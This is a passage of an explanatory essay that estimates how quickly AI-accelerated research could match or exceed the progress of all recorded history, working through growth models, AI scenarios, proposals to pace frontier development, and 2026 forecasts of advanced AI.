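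amount added: H₂ − H₁ > H₁ − H₀

proportional growth: H₂ / H₁ > H₁ / H₀

Here H₀ is the index in 3000 BC, H₁ is its level at the start of the window and H₂ is its level at the end.

### Growth at a steady rate

The index rose about 335-fold, from 0.081 in 3000 BC to 27.1 in 2024. A period starting in 2024 would exceed earlier history in the amount added once the index passed 54, and in proportional growth once it passed about 9,100, another 335-fold rise. That last threshold is higher than the 3,300 that the 21st century as a whole has to reach, because progress from 2000 to 2024 counts as history for a period starting in 2024.

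A 335-fold rise is about 8.4 doublings. At a growth rate of g a year, it takes

ln(335) / ln(1 + g) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 10% a year, this is 5.81 / 0.0953, or 61 years. Exceeding history in the amount added takes just under one doubling.

| Growth of the index a year | Window by amount added | Window by proportional growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (recent rate) | 33 years | 280 years |
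| 5% | 14 years | 119 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 61 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 22 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 8.4 years |
| 900% (tenfold) | 4 months | 2.5 years |

For the period to be as short as five years, the index would have to grow by about 15% a year on the first measure and 220% a year on the second.

The world has already passed through one window by the stricter measure. DeLong points out that his index multiplied more between 1870 and 2020 than between 6000 BC and 1870. The index rose about 12-fold from 3000 BC to 1870 and 12-fold again by the late 1980s, so that window lasted just under 120 years. It was possible because growth became about six times as fast around 1870, when the earlier rise to be matched was only 12-fold. Another such window would need a 335-fold rise.

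The stricter column also depends on the choice of index. At 30% growth, matching history would take about 10 years if the index were income per head and 34 years if it were total world output, compared with 22 years for DeLong's compromise.

### Windows in the two AI scenarios

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes progress that starts slowly and speeds up, so no single growth rate fits it. Its two scenarios begin at parity, when AI research effort matches that of the world's human researchers. Research effort then grows fivefold a year in the conservative scenario and 25-fold in the aggressive one. If research effort grows steadily, the idea production function gives the level of technology after t years:

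A^β = 1 + (β × a) / (λ × s) × (e^(λ × s × t) − 1)

Technology, A, starts at 1. The constant a is technology's normal growth rate, 1.25%. The constant s is the natural logarithm of the factor by which research effort grows each year, so s is 1.61 for fivefold growth. As before, λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4.

In the conservative scenario, technology improves 33-fold in ten years, about a tenth of the way to a 335-fold increase. If research effort kept growing at the same rate, technology would reach that level 14.6 years from the start. In the aggressive scenario, it gets there in 7.6 years.

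The shortest window is somewhat shorter than this, because it leaves out the first few years, when technology barely speeds up. In the conservative scenario, it opens three years after parity and lasts 12.7 years, even though opening later means that slightly more progress counts as history.

These figures treat technology and DeLong's index as the same quantity, but they are different, and the index normally grows faster. An alternative is to count years of normal progress. At its usual rate, the index takes 280 years to rise 335-fold. The conservative scenario produces about that many years of normal progress in its first decade, so on this conversion it matches recorded history in almost exactly ten years.

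| Scenario | What has to rise 335-fold | Time from parity | Shortest window, proportional growth | Shortest window, amount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Technology | 14.6 years | 12.7 years | 17 months |
| Conservative | DeLong's index, at its usual relation to technology | 10 years | 8.1 years | 10 months |
| Aggressive | Technology | 7.6 years | 6.3 years | 8 months |
| Aggressive | DeLong's index, at its usual relation to technology | 5.3 years | 4 years | 5 months |

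Each pair of rows makes sense as a range. Better technology leads people to build more machines, which raises income further, so technology probably wouldn't have to rise the full 335-fold. But the index also counts population, which AI wouldn't increase.

The periods in the last column begin only once progress has reached full speed. Measured from parity, the first doubling of technology takes 4.3 years in the conservative scenario and 2.4 years in the aggressive one.

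The longer figures also hold only if growth in the scenarios continues for that long. Over 14.6 years in the conservative scenario, research effort rises 16-billion-fold and algorithms become about 650,000 times as efficient. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, AI would then learn more than six times as efficiently as people.

### What could make the window longer

The scenarios assume that thinking alone produces discoveries. Suppose instead that discoveries also require physical work, so that even unlimited thinking raises effective research effort only 3.3-fold. With unlimited thinking and physical work growing by 4% a year, the index would take about 250 years to rise 335-fold, compared with 280 years without AI.

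The length of the period then depends mostly on how fast people and robots can build laboratories. If physical research capacity doubled every two and a half years, as in the estimate for automated factories, the rise would take 45 years. It would take 20 years if capacity doubled every year, and 11 years if it doubled every six months. If thinking can always make up for slow experiments, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, the conservative scenario takes about 14 years instead of ten, and the aggressive one about seven instead of five.

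A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could matter even more. If progress depended on the logarithm of research effort and ideas got no harder to find, the conservative scenario would match history's proportional growth in about 21 years and the aggressive one in about 15. If ideas also got harder to find at the usual rate, both would take more than three centuries.

Some research has to happen in sequence, which limits how short the period could be. Exceeding all of recorded history in proportional terms takes at least 8.4 doublings. If no doubling could take less than a year, the period would last at least 8.4 years, however many AI researchers there were. If each doubling needed a new set of instruments that took five years to build, it would last at least 42 years. Exceeding recorded history in the amount added takes only one doubling, so the corresponding minimums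 would be one year and five years.

A minimum generation time for AI systems has a smaller effect. If each doubling of software quality took at least three months, a very large AI workforce might arrive about two years later, but this wouldn't slow the work that followed.

A ceiling on discovery has little effect on the length of the period unless it is quite low. Suppose the index follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, and would grow by 30% a year without one. With a ceiling 1,000 times today's level, matching history's 335-fold rise would take 24 years, compared with 22 without a ceiling. With a ceiling 400 times today's level it would take 29 years, and with one 300 times today's level it would never happen.

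### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and companies could also decide to lengthen the period. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given time. They also want governments to develop ways to check that companies and other countries comply, since anyone who slows down alone may fall behind. They warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

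In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made proposals of their own. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes an essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out what AI legislation should contain and lists steps Anthropic has already taken. OpenAI suggested tracking how well its models predict text, which could help companies agree on a pace.

Anthropic's main step was to delay the basic training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company may lose little time.

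Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This would lengthen the time between generations, and proportionally more as the pace increases. The wait would add about 15% to a generation that takes three months, and nearly half if AI shortened that to one month.

Delaying the start of the window doesn't change its length. To lengthen it, a rule has to limit the speed of progress. If every field were held to ten times its normal pace, matching history's proportional growth would take 28 years, and adding more than history did would take a little over three. At five times the normal pace, these periods would be 56 years and just under seven.

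Limits on AI's abilities are weaker than this, because a system that has stopped improving can still do research. Suppose an agreement froze AI at the level of human researchers, but companies kept increasing computing power 2.5-fold a year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, research effort would grow at that rate too, and the index would rise 335-fold in about 17 years. People would have more time to respond than in either of the AI scenarios, but progress would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

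### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have published many dates for advanced AI, but none of the main forecasts gives a date for when progress will exceed that of all recorded history. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's dates for AI that can take over AI research. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on forecasters who have recently moved their dates forward, including a group called Sentinel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a larger panel that includes people with excellent records of predicting world events.

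Two other sources cover progress up to 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the views of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, and on guidance from more than 100 experts.

| Source | Date | Who answered | Question | Answer |
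|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | The six authors | When would a company rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI? | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | The six authors | Will AI be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028? | 35–65% chance |
| Sentinel, in Croxton | November 2026 | Sentinel's forecasters | When will superhuman AI arrive? | About 2028, previously 2031 |
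| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, when will that happen? | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | Will AI's impact by 2040 be at least that of a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture? | Experts 35%, superforecasters 31.5% |
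| Sacher and colleagues | August 2026 | 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | Yes: 91% of staff, 39% of adults |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | The report's writers | How will AI progress up to 2030? | It could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically |

The dates forecast for advanced AI mostly indicate when the period might begin, not how long it would last. They need care even as start dates, because the AI Futures Project's first milestone concerns research at an AI company, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios begin when AI matches researchers in every field. If AI reached that level in 2028, the conservative scenario would match history's proportional growth sometime between about 2038 and 2043, and the aggressive one would do so in the mid-2030s.

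MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in early 2025 that parity seemed likely within two decades. They gave roughly even odds that AI-driven software research would accelerate.

### How much weight the early dates can bear

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast quickly. Less than three months earlier, the author who expected the fastest AI progress had given only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human researchers before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI's own contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been otherwise. Even in the fastest version of their earlier model, the chance of such an acceleration by November was under 4%.

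They then tried several ways of extending recent trends. One assumes that AI's judgement about which research to pursue keeps improving at its recent pace, and reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. Another extends the productivity gains that AI company staff report, and gives mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, and half of these reached the milestone by February 2027. Adding a second condition, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, gives a later date.

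Most of these methods rely on what Anthropic and its staff report about the same few months, so they aren't independent. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, also wants far more concrete evidence.

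The group's dates have also moved in both directions. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, put superintelligence in 2027. In December 2025 the group's updated model gave 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. Within a year the group was back to 2027 for a similar milestone. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but a date that moves by seven years and back in 20 months probably needs a wide margin of error.

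Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He argues that the METR report shouldn't have changed anyone's mind so much, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

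The record of past forecasts is a good reason not to dismiss the early dates, however. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate for a period of six to 18 months.

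Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already do 3.1-hour tasks at that success rate. The panel also answered before AI solved any of the great problems in mathematics, so its median of 2050 may well be out of date.

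### From forecasts to recorded history

The panel's median of 2050 is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AI could outperform very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The typical expert gave this an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

Whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2050 makes little difference to the century's total. If the index kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would reach about 100 in 2088. Ten years of conservative growth would then multiply it 33-fold, reaching the century's proportional threshold of 3,300 by 2098. AI could therefore arrive 60 years later than the AI Futures Project expects and still make the 21st century exceed recorded history on both measures, provided research effort then grew as the scenario assumes.

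A technology can transform society without producing much knowledge quickly, so the panel's question about AI's impact by 2040 may not measure intellectual progress, even though it sounds closest to a comparison with all of recorded history. In DeLong's index, the value of useful ideas rose only from 0.062 in 8000 BC to 0.081 in 3000 BC, about 30% in the first five thousand years of farming. An expert who expects AI to matter as much as agriculture may therefore expect far less than a 335-fold rise.

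One Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would be a small part of a single year's science, so the 91% of Anthropic's staff who expect AI to be capable of it don't necessarily expect progress close to that of all recorded history. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 44% of the public expected AI to have this capability in a September survey of 7,613 adults, up from 39% in August.

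The same survey gives a more useful figure for economic growth. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) explains that Sacher and colleagues fed people's answers about AI and their work into an economic model. The public's median answers imply that the American economy will grow by 5.4% in 2030, while those of Anthropic's staff imply 17.1%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 内部调查* that the economy grew by 2.2% last year.

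If the whole world grew at these rates, output would double in about 13 years at the public's rate and 4.4 years at the staff's. Total output has risen nearly 8,000-fold since 3000 BC, and repeating that would take about 170 years at the public's rate and 57 at the staff's. So even at the growth rate implied for 2030 by the answers of the people building these systems, the stricter window would last for decades. Growth might keep accelerating after 2030, though, and knowledge could grow much faster than the economy.
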